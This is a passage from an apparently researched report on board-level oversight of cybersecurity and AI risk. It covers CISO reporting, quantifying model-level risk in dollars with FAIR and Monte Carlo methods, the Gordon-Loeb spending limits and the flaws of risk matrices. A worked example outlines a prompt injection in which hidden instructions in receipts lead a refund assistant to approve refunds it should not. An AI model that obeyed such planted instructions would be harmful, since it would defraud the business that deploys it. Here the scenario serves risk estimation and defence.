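
| Question | Directors without expertise | Directors with expertise | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 23% | 100% | 92% |
| Is it a concern that CISOs filter their reports? | 38% | 80% | 75% |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 33% | 80% | 75% |

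The groups are small: at most 15 directors without expertise, five with it, and 16 executives and consultants. (The paper's count for the 38% is four people, which doesn't match the percentage, so that figure may be slightly off.)

Directors with cybersecurity expertise have an interest in saying that boards need people like them. The executives' views are somewhat more credible, because an expert on the board makes their work harder. One CISO complained that such directors may get too involved and take up the security team's time. But CISOs may share the directors' interest if they hope to join a board one day. Lowry and colleagues did not measure whether companies with expert directors had fewer or less costly incidents, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the expertise is worth.

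One of the directors without expertise said that a board's job is judgement, not expertise. Another thought that a former CISO might lack broader experience, and that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today. A non-executive director in the British interviews thought it wrong to leave the subject to a single expert, because every board member should know a little about it. The NACD, the US association of corporate directors, also prefers that boards build a shared understanding of cyber risk rather than rush to find one specialist.

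These are reasonable points about whom to appoint, but they don't show that a board without expertise can tell when its CISO is wrong. Most boards lack that expertise. Lowry and colleagues checked the filings of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience. A 2026 Harvard Business Review article, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, cites a study of 239 directors who served on cybersecurity committees at 62 firms, which found that only one had a formal education in the subject.

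Model-level risks probably widen the gap. One expert director warned Lowry and colleagues that knowing about technology is not the same as knowing about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, a director who has spent a career defending networks may know little about poisoning or extraction.

### Is it only a problem of translation?

People in the field often say that security specialists talk about technology while directors understand business, so someone has to translate the technology into business terms. The NACD wants boards to make management speak the language of business risk. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Reporting Cyber Risk to Boards* says that many CISOs don't speak "Board language" and aren't invited to report.

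Translating technical risks into business terms helps boards understand them. An expert director described briefings that end with the directors nodding and thanking the CISO, although the two sides have not communicated at all. A CISO quoted in *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) doesn't tell the board that a certain type of ransomware is really bad, because that would mean nothing to the directors. Instead, this CISO explains how vulnerable the company is, what an attack might cost, and what it would cost to reduce the risk.

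Even a clear report can mislead a board. One CISO told Lowry and colleagues about a former chief information officer who used board presentations as a sales pitch and wanted the CISO to show performance in the best possible light. The message was that everything was on track, when it was not going so smoothly. The directors could understand this message without a translator, but they needed a way to find out that it was misleading.

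It is unclear how common this is. Lowry and colleagues asked another 33 CISOs what percentage of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. All but one thought that some do, and the median answer was 40%. But only 2% of those invited replied, and they were guessing about other people, so the 40% is not an estimate of how many CISOs do it.

Da Silva and Jensen raise a more basic doubt about what the CISO is translating from. In 2019 and 2020, they interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, including two chief executives, two finance chiefs and one non-executive director. The companies were publicly listed, and most were multinationals based in the UK. They compare the CISO to a soothsayer, who reads signs that others can't, advises rulers on what to do, and may lose the job if the prophecy displeases them or fails.

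They don't mean this as an insult. A CISO often has to interpret incomplete evidence. One said that security was not a science at all and described relying on judgement and gut feeling as well as data. Another was frustrated that senior people wanted a clear answer where there wasn't one. Simple language can't supply the missing evidence. If the lender's CISO tells the board there is a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million leak, the directors will understand the sentence, but they won't know that the 5% is little better than a guess unless someone tells them.

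### The incentive to keep security mysterious

Da Silva and Jensen argue that CISOs can gain from keeping cyber security mysterious. CISOs feel insecure in their jobs, and one said it was implicit in the role that the CISO gets fired if something goes wrong. A company could replace its CISO fairly easily if security were an established science with repeatable methods, but it is harder to replace someone who practises what one participant called a "dark art". Predicting ever more sophisticated threats may also discourage senior people from removing the person who understands them. Da Silva and Jensen call such self-serving behaviour "cyber sophistry".

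This is their interpretation, and the interviews support it only in part. None of the CISOs they quote admitted to making the subject obscure on purpose, and several described trying to make it clearer. One tried to keep explanations "as monosyllabic as we can", and another thought CISOs had a duty to teach their listeners enough of the language to have a chance of understanding. Someone who calls security a dark art may simply find it difficult. Da Silva and Jensen recruited participants largely through their own professional contacts, and the interviewer was a practising CISO. This may have made the participants more open, but it may also have biased the interviews and the analysis.

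There is better evidence that people could mislead boards and executives about risk than that they want to. One CISO, who made a point of being honest, said it would be very easy to mislead the board because the directors don't know enough and so have to have some faith. A chief executive described having to judge on the spot whether somebody was "bullshitting or not", and a glossary would not solve either problem.

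A CISO may exaggerate risk to win money for the security team, or understate it to protect their own reputation or their boss's. A director therefore can't correct for the bias by always assuming that the CISO overstates the danger. For model-level risk, the CISO may also depend on a machine learning team that has its own reasons to describe the model as safe, and may pass on a misleading account in good faith.

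Boards can depend less on one person's account. Opdenbusch and colleagues advise that the CISO should not be the only person who trains the board, and Da Silva and Jensen suggest that companies may need more security expertise at senior level, possibly among the non-executive directors. The independent review that the expert director asked for served the same purpose. For the lender, such a review might mean paying someone outside the security and machine learning teams to try to extract customer records from the model.

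### Complaints from both sides

Directors and executives complain that security reports are too technical. One finance chief told Da Silva and Jensen about having to "unpick" information full of acronyms. An executive in the British study said a board had a problem if anyone was discussing which antivirus tool the company used. The expert director who described the nodding boards said briefings were either too technical to understand or too abstract to examine.

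Directors want different things from security reports, which makes it hard for a CISO to know what to present. One non-executive director wanted to hear about data losses, near misses and whether the company had come close to breaking any regulation. Another thought security might get two minutes and wanted a chart of the few actions that needed money. One CISO aimed for a moderate level of detail, but sometimes got very specific questions about tiny parts of a report and at other times heard that the report was too detailed. Another CISO doubted that anyone could write a guide to talking to boards and called the process trial and error.

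CISOs complain that boards show little real interest. One found most boards impatient and said they repeatedly asked whether the pace and budget were right. Others told Lowry and colleagues that boards asked more questions after a breach at another company made the news. An expert director said that boards treat the briefing as a compliance exercise until someone hacks their company. A consultant told Opdenbusch and colleagues that directors want to buy a fix that will keep them safe for the next few years, and don't want to hear that they must maintain some competence of their own.

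Opdenbusch and colleagues argue that non-executive directors often avoid basic questions for fear of exposing how little they know about IT. If so, a CISO may mistake directors' confusion for boredom. The idea is plausible, but only four of the 18 participants made this point, and two of them were not non-executive directors. One CISO responded by training the directors so that they could ask harder questions. This is generous, but it also lets the CISO shape what they ask.

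Sometimes a single director can change the pattern. One non-executive director who knew about cybersecurity noticed that the company had begun sending more technical people to board meetings, and had heard that the director's own questions were the reason. Directors' questions and the reports they receive can apparently improve each other.

### What directors hear about AI

Evidence about AI in particular is limited. IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026) reports that eight of the 17 directors surveyed (47%) thought CISOs' reporting on AI and emerging technology needed improvement. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds, even if the directors had been chosen at random.

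The same directors were most critical of reporting on evolving threats, which nine of the 17 (53%) said needed improvement, one more than for AI. They were happier with reports on regulation, which 14 rated satisfactory or better. A difference of six people in so small a group is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence. A CISO can tell directors with some confidence what a regulation requires, but the likely effect of a new attack on the company's own model is mostly a matter of judgement. One director had a clear picture of current risk but wanted to hear more about future risks, including those from AI, and what the company should change.

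The CAP Group, one of IANS's partners in the survey, advises directors on cybersecurity and AI, so it benefits if boards feel badly informed. But the sample size is a much bigger reason for caution.

The article in Harvard Business Review, which draws on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives who deal with boards, criticizes boards for ignoring security when they talk about AI. This could happen even in a conscientious company. The directors might discuss AI in terms of growth and competition, and leave security to the audit committee, where the CISO reports on networks and passwords. The board would then discuss the lender's plan to sell its credit scores online, and the committee would discuss data protection, but neither would ask whether clients could extract customer records from the model.

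## Can a model-level risk be stated in money?

Boards mainly decide how much to spend on cybersecurity, so it helps to state risks to them in money. The arithmetic for a model-level risk is simple, and a company can often estimate the cost of an incident from figures it already has. The likelihood is harder to estimate, because hardly anyone has measured it for attacks on models.

An online retailer might use a language model as a refund assistant that reads customers' messages and receipts and can issue refunds without human approval. An attacker hides instructions in a receipt, telling the assistant to approve the refund regardless of the order history. If this prompt injection works once, the attacker can repeat it from hundreds of accounts or sell the method to others. All figures for this retailer are invented.

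### From a scenario to an estimate

The analyst first defines the event. "Prompt injection" is too vague to price, since many successful injections would only make the assistant write something silly. A better definition is that within the next year, outsiders use hidden instructions to get refunds they aren't owed, and the retailer loses at least $500,000 before it stops them. Two people could check the year-end accounts and agree on whether it had happened, provided somebody noticed the fraud.

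The analyst then estimates the frequency and the cost as ranges, starting with a yearly chance of 5% to 15%. The cost is easier to estimate because the retailer knows its average refund, how many refunds the assistant issues a day and how long the finance team takes to notice odd totals. After adding the cost of an investigation and of running without the assistant for a while, the analyst estimates $0.5 million to $3.5 million.

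A computer then simulates many years, using a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For each year, it draws a chance from the first range and uses a random number to decide whether the incident happens. If it does, the computer draws a cost from the second range. If every value in each range is equally likely, about 9,000 of 10,000 simulated years pass without a loss, and the average loss across all 10,000 is about $200,000. This average is the expected annual loss, and multiplying the average chance by the average cost (10% × $2 million) gives the same figure.

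The simulation also shows how often the loss exceeds each amount:

| Yearly loss of more than | Chance |
|---|---|
| $0 | 10% |
| $1 million | 8.3% |
| $2 million | 5% |
| $3 million | 1.7% |

Executives need this as well as the average, since the retailer loses either nothing or at least $500,000, never the average of $200,000. They can compare the 1.7% with their risk appetite and ask whether the company could absorb a $3 million loss. But no simulated year costs more than $3.5 million, because the analyst ruled out larger losses at the start. If that limit is wrong, running more simulated years wouldn't reveal it.

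### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a standard version of this procedure for information security in general. It defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. ISACA's *Case Study* describes its use at the Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom, where the security team was dissatisfied with coloured grids, partly because it was unclear what "red" or "high" meant.

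FAIR splits both halves of the estimate into smaller parts. CIS's *FAIR*, an explanation from the Center for Internet Security, divides the frequency of losses into the number of attempts and the share of attempts that succeed. If outsiders make 40 serious attempts on the refund assistant a year and one in 400 succeeds, the retailer should expect 0.1 incidents a year, or roughly a 10% chance of one. Splitting the estimate is useful because different people know different parts of it. The fraud team may have some idea of the attempts, and a red team can test how many succeed. (FAIR calls the share that succeed "vulnerability", which is confusing, because security staff normally use the word for a flaw.)

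The cost consists of primary losses, such as lost productivity and the cost of replacement and response, and secondary losses, such as fines and damage to reputation. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), an analyst may report the whole distribution or one summary number, depending on what the decision-maker asked for, and may then model the effect of controls.

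Two published adaptations apply FAIR to AI. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* covers generative AI in five steps, which begin with working out how the company is exposed and end with comparing treatments. The sample result is a 5% probability in the next year that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model, leading to $5 million in losses. That is an expected annual loss of $250,000, which a manager can understand at once. But the result gives no range for either number. It also describes the tool as an open-source model like ChatGPT, which is not open source, so the description of the event needs correcting too. Lebo works for Safe Security, a vendor in this field.

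*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) is the fuller adaptation. It treats a model's accuracy and robustness as part of its resistance to attack, so a team that doesn't check its model's performance gets a lower score for its defences. It classes fines for breaches of privacy or fairness as secondary losses.

Enríquez works through an example in which attackers poison a model's data so that the model favours men over women. The attackers try between one and ten times a year, most likely five. Each successful attack costs $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity and usually leads to a fine of $4,000 to $14,000. Over 1,000 simulated years, the expected annual loss is $55,884. The loss is below $30,743 in a tenth of the years and above $87,879 in another tenth.

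In this example, Enríquez rates the attackers' capability at 20% to 80% and the defences at 10% to 30%. In FAIR, an attack succeeds when capability exceeds resistance, so nearly every attempt succeeds. The inputs therefore imply about five successful poisonings a year, which is a lot. Multiplying weighted averages of the inputs by hand gives about $56,000, almost exactly the simulated figure. The last three digits of $55,884 are meaningless, because with a spread this wide and only 1,000 simulated years, a second run could easily change the average by several hundred dollars. Enríquez offers the numbers as a simple illustration and doesn't claim to have measured them. But a manager who saw $55,884 on a slide would probably take it for a measurement, so it would be more honest to write "somewhere between $30,000 and $90,000".

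The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, quotes a warning from Martin Stanley of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the fixed measurements of cybersecurity are "out the window" for AI systems, because similar queries can produce different outputs. The institute replies that FAIR already works with scenarios and ranges. That reply is reasonable but limited, because a wide range only shows that the analyst doesn't know the number.

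### When is protection worth its price?

Suppose a vendor offers the retailer a filter that checks messages and receipts for hidden instructions. It costs $120,000 a year and cuts the chance of the incident by 60%. The average yearly gain is

chance × $2 million × 60% − $120,000.

At a 10% chance, the retailer breaks even by buying the filter. At 5% it loses $60,000 a year, and at 20% it gains $120,000.

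The filter also blocks some genuine refund requests. If it blocks 0.5% of 200,000 a year, 1,000 customers have to wait for a human. At an average of $40 each in staff time and lost business, that costs another $40,000 a year.

| Yearly chance of the incident | Average saving | Gain after the filter's price | Gain after lost business too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | −$60,000 | −$100,000 |
| 10% | $120,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
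| 13.3% | $160,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

The lost business raises the filter's break-even chance from 10% to 13.3%. The decision now depends on whether the true chance is above 13.3%, and nobody has measured that chance.

The retailer can, however, measure the lost business by running the filter on last month's genuine requests and counting how many it blocks. If it blocks 2% instead of 0.5%, the lost business comes to $160,000 and the break-even chance rises to 23.3%. The lender could similarly apply its less accurate scores to old loans and count the extra defaults. A technical team that leaves this cost out risks having the finance chief find it later. But once the cost has been measured, the request weighs it against a benefit that is still a guess, and a cautious finance chief may trust only the cost.

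Sometimes a cheaper measure is worth buying without settling which probability is right. If a daily limit on the assistant's total refunds keeps any incident below $200,000, it saves $1.8 million when the incident happens. The limit costs $18,000 a year, including the delays on busy days, so it breaks even at a 1% chance, and the retailer should buy it whether the true chance is 5% or 20%. With the limit in place, the filter would save at most $120,000 a year even if the incident were certain to happen, so it would no longer be worth its combined cost of $160,000. The order in which a team presents its options can therefore matter more than the quality of its estimate.

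### Why the chance is so hard to estimate

A company's own history is weak evidence of how likely an incident is. An assistant with a true yearly chance of 5% would run for two years without a known incident about 90% of the time, and one with a chance of 20% would still do so 64% of the time. Two years without a known incident therefore barely help the company distinguish a filter that loses $100,000 a year from one that gains $80,000.

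Attacks may have occurred even in years with no recorded incidents, since the technical team may not be monitoring the model for them. A refund that an attacker obtained by prompt injection looks like any other refund in the accounts, and if the finance team spots it, they may record it as ordinary customer fraud.

Tests help with only part of the estimate. A red team can send the assistant 1,000 malicious receipts and count the successes, but this doesn't show how often real attackers will try or how much they will take. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), from SaferAI, likewise says that language models' capabilities indicate risk but don't measure it, and that there are very few direct measurements of actual harm. In its pilot study, experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI, to estimate probabilities. An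 expert who learned that a model could solve a certain task might raise the estimated chance of success in creating malware by 5%. The test result gives the expert a reason to raise the estimate, but the expert still has to judge by how much.

Attackers also respond to defences, and the vendor's 60% does not account for this. As Grosse and colleagues note, most defences against evasion are caught in an arms race. There is little reason to expect filters for prompt injection to be different. If the retailer's filter prevents 60% of incidents for six months, but only 20% for the next six because attackers have learned to get round it, the average for the year is 40%, and the break-even chance rises from 13.3% to 20%. Attackers' responses can also help the retailer, since a thief who meets a filter may move on to another retailer.

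Successful attacks also attract more attacks. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model this for cybersecurity in general, with each attack temporarily raising the chance of the next. In their simulations, a company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by following a fixed plan. The model also accounts for protection losing value as technology becomes obsolete. It assumes that the cost of a breach doesn't depend on how many attacks are under way, partly because public data on cyber losses was scarce.

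The system itself may change before the year is over. A supplier can replace the language model behind the assistant, or the retailer can let it issue vouchers as well as refunds. After either change, last spring's tests describe a different product. The new model may be safer. FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* similarly criticizes assessments of outside suppliers, which often rely on a security certificate issued at a single point in time. An estimate for a model should at least include the test date and the version the team tested.

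### What the records can supply

Pooled records from many companies could, in principle, solve much of this. If 50 retailers ran similar assistants for a year, a 5% chance of an incident at each would produce two or three incidents, and a 20% chance would produce about ten, a noticeable difference. An analyst using these records would need to know how many retailers ran the assistants and trust that those that had an incident reported it.

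Public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports, supply neither. A press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), cites a count by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that rose by over 150%, from 179 incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Only a rise in the last of these would show that the retailer's assistant had become more dangerous. For most types of harm, figures on use do not exist or are not public.

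Database entries also vary in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries described whole groups of users. Dividing the number of entries by the number of companies, or even users, would therefore give a meaningless rate.

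Some errors in the databases raise the incident count and others lower it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger effect. If so, the recorded number is a minimum, which is also how Mengesha and colleagues use it. A minimum can show a doubtful executive that a type of incident is real, but it can't establish whether the yearly chance is 5% or 20%.

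The entries also tend to lack the details an analyst needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases mostly hold high-level information. In its example, a chatbot made offensive remarks and the recorded cause was "distributional bias". The retailer couldn't learn from such an entry which defence would have worked. Costs are often missing too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings, but could not observe what the incidents cost. When a filing left out the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company hadn't disclosed the cost.

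Insurers record costs, but seldom under the heading of AI. Allianz says that, on current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that many AI losses are recorded under categories such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. If a face recognition tool violates someone's privacy, the claim could count as AI, privacy or both. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large grey area in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

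Allianz sells insurance, so it benefits if companies believe in large hidden losses. That makes its admission that confirmed losses are small more convincing than its phrase "the tip of the iceberg". Both could be true. Misfiled claims are a real problem, but no one can estimate the hidden losses from the claims that insurers have identified.

Even a correctly labelled AI loss may be irrelevant to a model-level risk. Allianz's categories include lawsuits against executives who exaggerated what their AI could do, and frauds in which criminals used AI. Arup, an engineering firm, lost £20 million after fraudsters deceived one of its employees with a deepfake video call. The fraudsters did not manipulate any of Arup's models, so the figure is no guide to what the refund assistant might lose.

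For now, the best source of data may be the company itself. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, failures caught before they do harm, as aviation has long done through confidential reports. The retailer could have staff review a random sample of refunds each week and record every receipt with hidden instructions, whether or not the assistant obeyed them. After a few months it would have a rough idea of the number of attempts, although the reviews would still miss rare and clever ones. A shared system would do more, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes an incident database at NIST, modeled on aviation's, because data on the frequency and severity of losses are missing.

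### Is there a limit to sensible spending?

A well-known result in the economics of cybersecurity seems to avoid some of these difficulties. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They proved that for two classes of mathematical function, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This figure is an upper limit, though it is easily misread as advice to spend 37%.

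In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is that chance after it spends z. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The company chooses z to make

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

as large as possible. The first part is the reduction in expected loss and the second is the bill. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar of spending saves only a dollar of expected loss.

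The result depends on how quickly spending on protection reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb considered two functions for the chance of a breach after spending z, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how effective the spending is. For both, the best z stays below vL/e, which is about 37% of the expected loss vL.

Suppose the retailer could buy protection in any amount, and the chance of an incident followed the first function with β = 1, so that spending $50,000 halves it:

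| Yearly spending | Chance of the incident | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | 3.3% | $67,000 | $167,000 |
| $150,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The optimal spending here is $50,000, or 25% of the original expected loss. With β = 1, the optimal share never exceeds 25%, however effective the spending. Gordon and Loeb say the optimal share is in most cases substantially below 37%.

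The limit also doesn't apply to every purchase. For example, a filter might cost $120,000, remove 90% of the risk and be sold only as a whole. At a 10% chance of loss, it would reduce the retailer's expected loss by $180,000 a year, so the retailer should buy it even though the price is 60% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that security measures often can't be bought in part, and they treat continuously adjustable spending as an approximation. They also assume that the company cares only about average outcomes, and they exclude catastrophic losses.

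Other functions give other limits. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built an example that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings it close to 100%. Willemson assumed that a company can remove a threat entirely if it spends enough, which makes it worth spending more. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume either of the original functions describes a real situation. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that the defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

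All of this work is theoretical and concerns information security in general. Applying it to a model-level risk is also difficult because z includes only money spent on security. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but useless. The same is true of a refund assistant that refuses every request. The retailer therefore has to add the cost of lost usefulness to its security spending, as it did with the filter.

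The 37% is also a percentage of an expected loss that is itself a guess. It comes to about $37,000 if the yearly chance of the loss is 5% and $147,000 if it is 20%, so a team that doesn't know the chance can't rely on the result. The figure is probably most useful for prompting questions. If a vendor wants nearly the whole expected loss for a protection that the retailer could buy in smaller amounts, the finance chief should ask what the last few thousand dollars achieve.

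### Rough ranges and false authority

The main argument for estimating anyway is that the company makes the judgement either way. An executive who turns down the filter because it isn't worth $160,000 a year is acting as if the chance were below 13.3%. Stating that figure openly lets other people disagree with it. Enríquez adds that data scientists express uncertainty in numbers every day, and blames risk managers from other fields for bringing in checklists and coloured grids.

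Some evidence suggests that rough inputs can be good enough. In *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, Fielder, König and colleagues (2017) used a model to choose among ten security controls against 13 software weaknesses, with varying uncertainty about how well the controls worked. The uncertainty changed which controls the model chose. But at all except the smallest budget, it changed the average expected damage by less than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, because several combinations of controls were about equally good.

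This is encouraging for a CISO dividing a fixed budget, but less relevant to the refund assistant. Fielder and colleagues tested uncertainty of up to 25% around the most likely values, whereas an estimate of the chance of an attack on a model could be wrong by a factor of ten. Their simulation also covered ordinary cybersecurity with a budget already set, while the retailer still has to decide whether to spend the money at all.

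The objection is that a guess looks more reliable once it is stated in dollars. Directors spend much of their time with audited accounts, where a figure like $200,000 is the sum of actual invoices. The CISO's first draft may include the range and the warnings, but these can easily be cut before it reaches the board, because "$200,000" is shorter than an explanation of where it came from. None of the modelling papers tested whether directors trust such figures too much, but the worry is reasonable.

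A worse problem is that the people who make the guess often want a particular answer. A security team that hopes to buy the filter can change the recommendation from no to yes by putting the chance at 15% instead of 10%. Nobody could prove the team wrong, even afterwards, because a year without an incident is likely at either figure. The retailer could reduce the temptation by having someone outside the team set the range before anyone calculates the break-even chance.

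A company could also check whether its reviewers are paying attention. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to estimate 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of the existing estimates and the reasons given for them. A trial with one expert can't establish much, but the company could copy the idea in an afternoon. If a reviewer approves a made-up probability of 40%, their approval of the other figures is weak evidence that those figures are sound.

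A rough range can be enough to decide whether to buy a safeguard, depending on where the safeguard's break-even chance falls. The analyst's range for the refund assistant was 5% to 15%. The daily limit on refunds breaks even at 1%, well below the range, so the estimate supports buying it even if it is quite badly wrong. The filter breaks even at 13.3%, inside the range, so the estimate isn't precise enough to show whether to buy it. Quoting an expected annual loss of $200,000 would hide that.

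Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they regard that uncertainty as a finding in its own right. If the retailer's team thinks the yearly chance of an incident could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, the expected annual loss is somewhere between $2,000 and $400,000, and the midpoint would be made up. The team would do better to tell the executives that an incident could plausibly cost $3.5 million, that the filter pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above 13.3%, and that nobody in the company knows whether the chance is that high.

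## Do charts, coloured grids and probability words change decisions?

Many companies place risks on a risk matrix instead of estimating them in dollars. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually coloured green, amber and red. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) calls matrices the most widespread risk management tools. Even directors who have never heard of model extraction have probably seen dozens of them.

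The evidence on whether such displays help people decide comes from outside AI. Most participants in the experiments were members of the public, online workers or students, and they judged floods, lotteries and household products, so directors may respond differently.

### What a cell leaves out

Suppose one cell of a matrix covers likelihoods from 1% to 10% a year and impacts from $1 million to $10 million.

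| Risk | Likelihood band | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing $2 million | 1% to 10% | $40,000 |
| 9% chance of losing $9 million | 1% to 10% | $810,000 |
| 11% chance of losing $1.1 million | Above 10% | $121,000 |

The first two risks fall in the same cell and have the same colour, although the second costs 20 times as much on average. The third can rank above both because it falls in a higher likelihood band, even though its expected loss is about a seventh of the second's.

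Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example that Cox and colleagues took from a US military standard. Under that standard, fuel leaks of one ounce five times an hour, which add up to 52.5 pounds a week, would arguably rate as medium, and a leak of ten pounds once a week as high.

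A more immediate problem for a team seeking money is that a useful defence may not change a risk's position on the grid. The training method that the machine learning team wants would cut the lender's chance of a $4 million leak from 5% to 2.5%, saving $100,000 a year on average, but the risk would stay in the cell described above. Cutting the 11% chance of losing $1.1 million to 9% would save only $22,000 a year, yet that risk would drop a band. Cox concludes that companies can't allocate money effectively using a matrix's categories. The grid also leaves out what each defence costs.

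A single cell can't show much uncertainty either. The analyst for the online retailer put the chance of refund fraud at 5% to 15% and the cost at $0.5 million to $3.5 million. Each range crosses a boundary on the grid, so the risk could fall in any of four cells. Somebody has to pick one, and a director who sees the finished grid can't tell that the other three were possible.

### Can a matrix be worse than guessing?

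Cox's harshest criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood falls as impact rises. This pattern is common, partly because companies work hardest to prevent the worst incidents.

A grid with only four cells, divided at a 50% chance and a $5 million cost, shows how this happens. A risk rates as low if both its chance and its cost are low, and as medium if only one of them is high. A 15% chance of losing $6 million is therefore medium, with an expected loss of $900,000, while a 35% chance of losing $4 million is low, with an expected loss of $1.4 million. If all the company's risks follow the same pattern, with the chance falling by ten percentage points for each extra $1 million of cost, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and the company would do better to set its priorities at random.

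*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a risk matrix on Canadian data for 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (the correlation was −0.81). The matrix gave the same low rating to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, a problem known as range compression. But it still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, and the researchers found wrong rankings only after they added four invented data points. The test was limited because the real data included no high risks and the researchers relied on their own judgement to score severity.

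Range compression therefore looks like the more common problem for a company. Rankings that are worse than random are also possible, but they depend on how the company's risks are distributed.

### Do people understand the grid?

A matrix might still be worth using if it helped people understand a risk faster or better than a paragraph of text. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021).

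In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about hypothetical flood risks. Some saw a short text, and others saw one of three matrices, with rectangular cells, square cells, or cells that grew larger towards the top right. The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register, where risks in each band are about five times as likely as those in the band below. Moving a risk from the top band to the one below therefore removes far more risk than moving it from the second-lowest band to the lowest, which is easy to forget when all the rows are the same height.

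People answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, for example by choosing which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood. The average score was 7.2 with text, 7.2 with square cells, 7.6 with the standard matrix and 7.8 with the growing cells. Only the growing cells did significantly better than text, by about half a question. Text may have done well because each display contained only one or two risks. A board paper with 30 risks would be harder to follow as text, and the experiment doesn't show how a matrix would compare.

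In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changing the labels produced a much larger improvement. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied whether the explanation of the levels appeared in a separate key or in the display itself.

| Display | Average score with labels 1 to 5 | Average score with labels 1 to 625 |
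|---|---|---|
| Text, separate key | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text, explanation built in | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard matrix, explanation built in | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Growing cells, explanation built in | 8.4 | 11.1 |

Overall, the new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18. The researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the one before, so the labels probably worked as a reminder. People could answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another by reading the labels, but the benefit remained when the researchers left those questions out. Text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as the best matrices, so the numbers seem to have helped more than the picture. Even with the new labels, people got more than seven of the 18 questions wrong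 on average.

Better understanding didn't change every choice. When participants could reduce either likelihood or impact at the same price, they slightly preferred to reduce impact, whichever display they saw.

The results may not apply to a board that sees a matrix every quarter. The 359 participants already used to matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, perhaps because they knew how to read it. A CISO switching to the new labels should probably explain them before the meeting where the board has to make a decision.

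### Crossing a colour boundary

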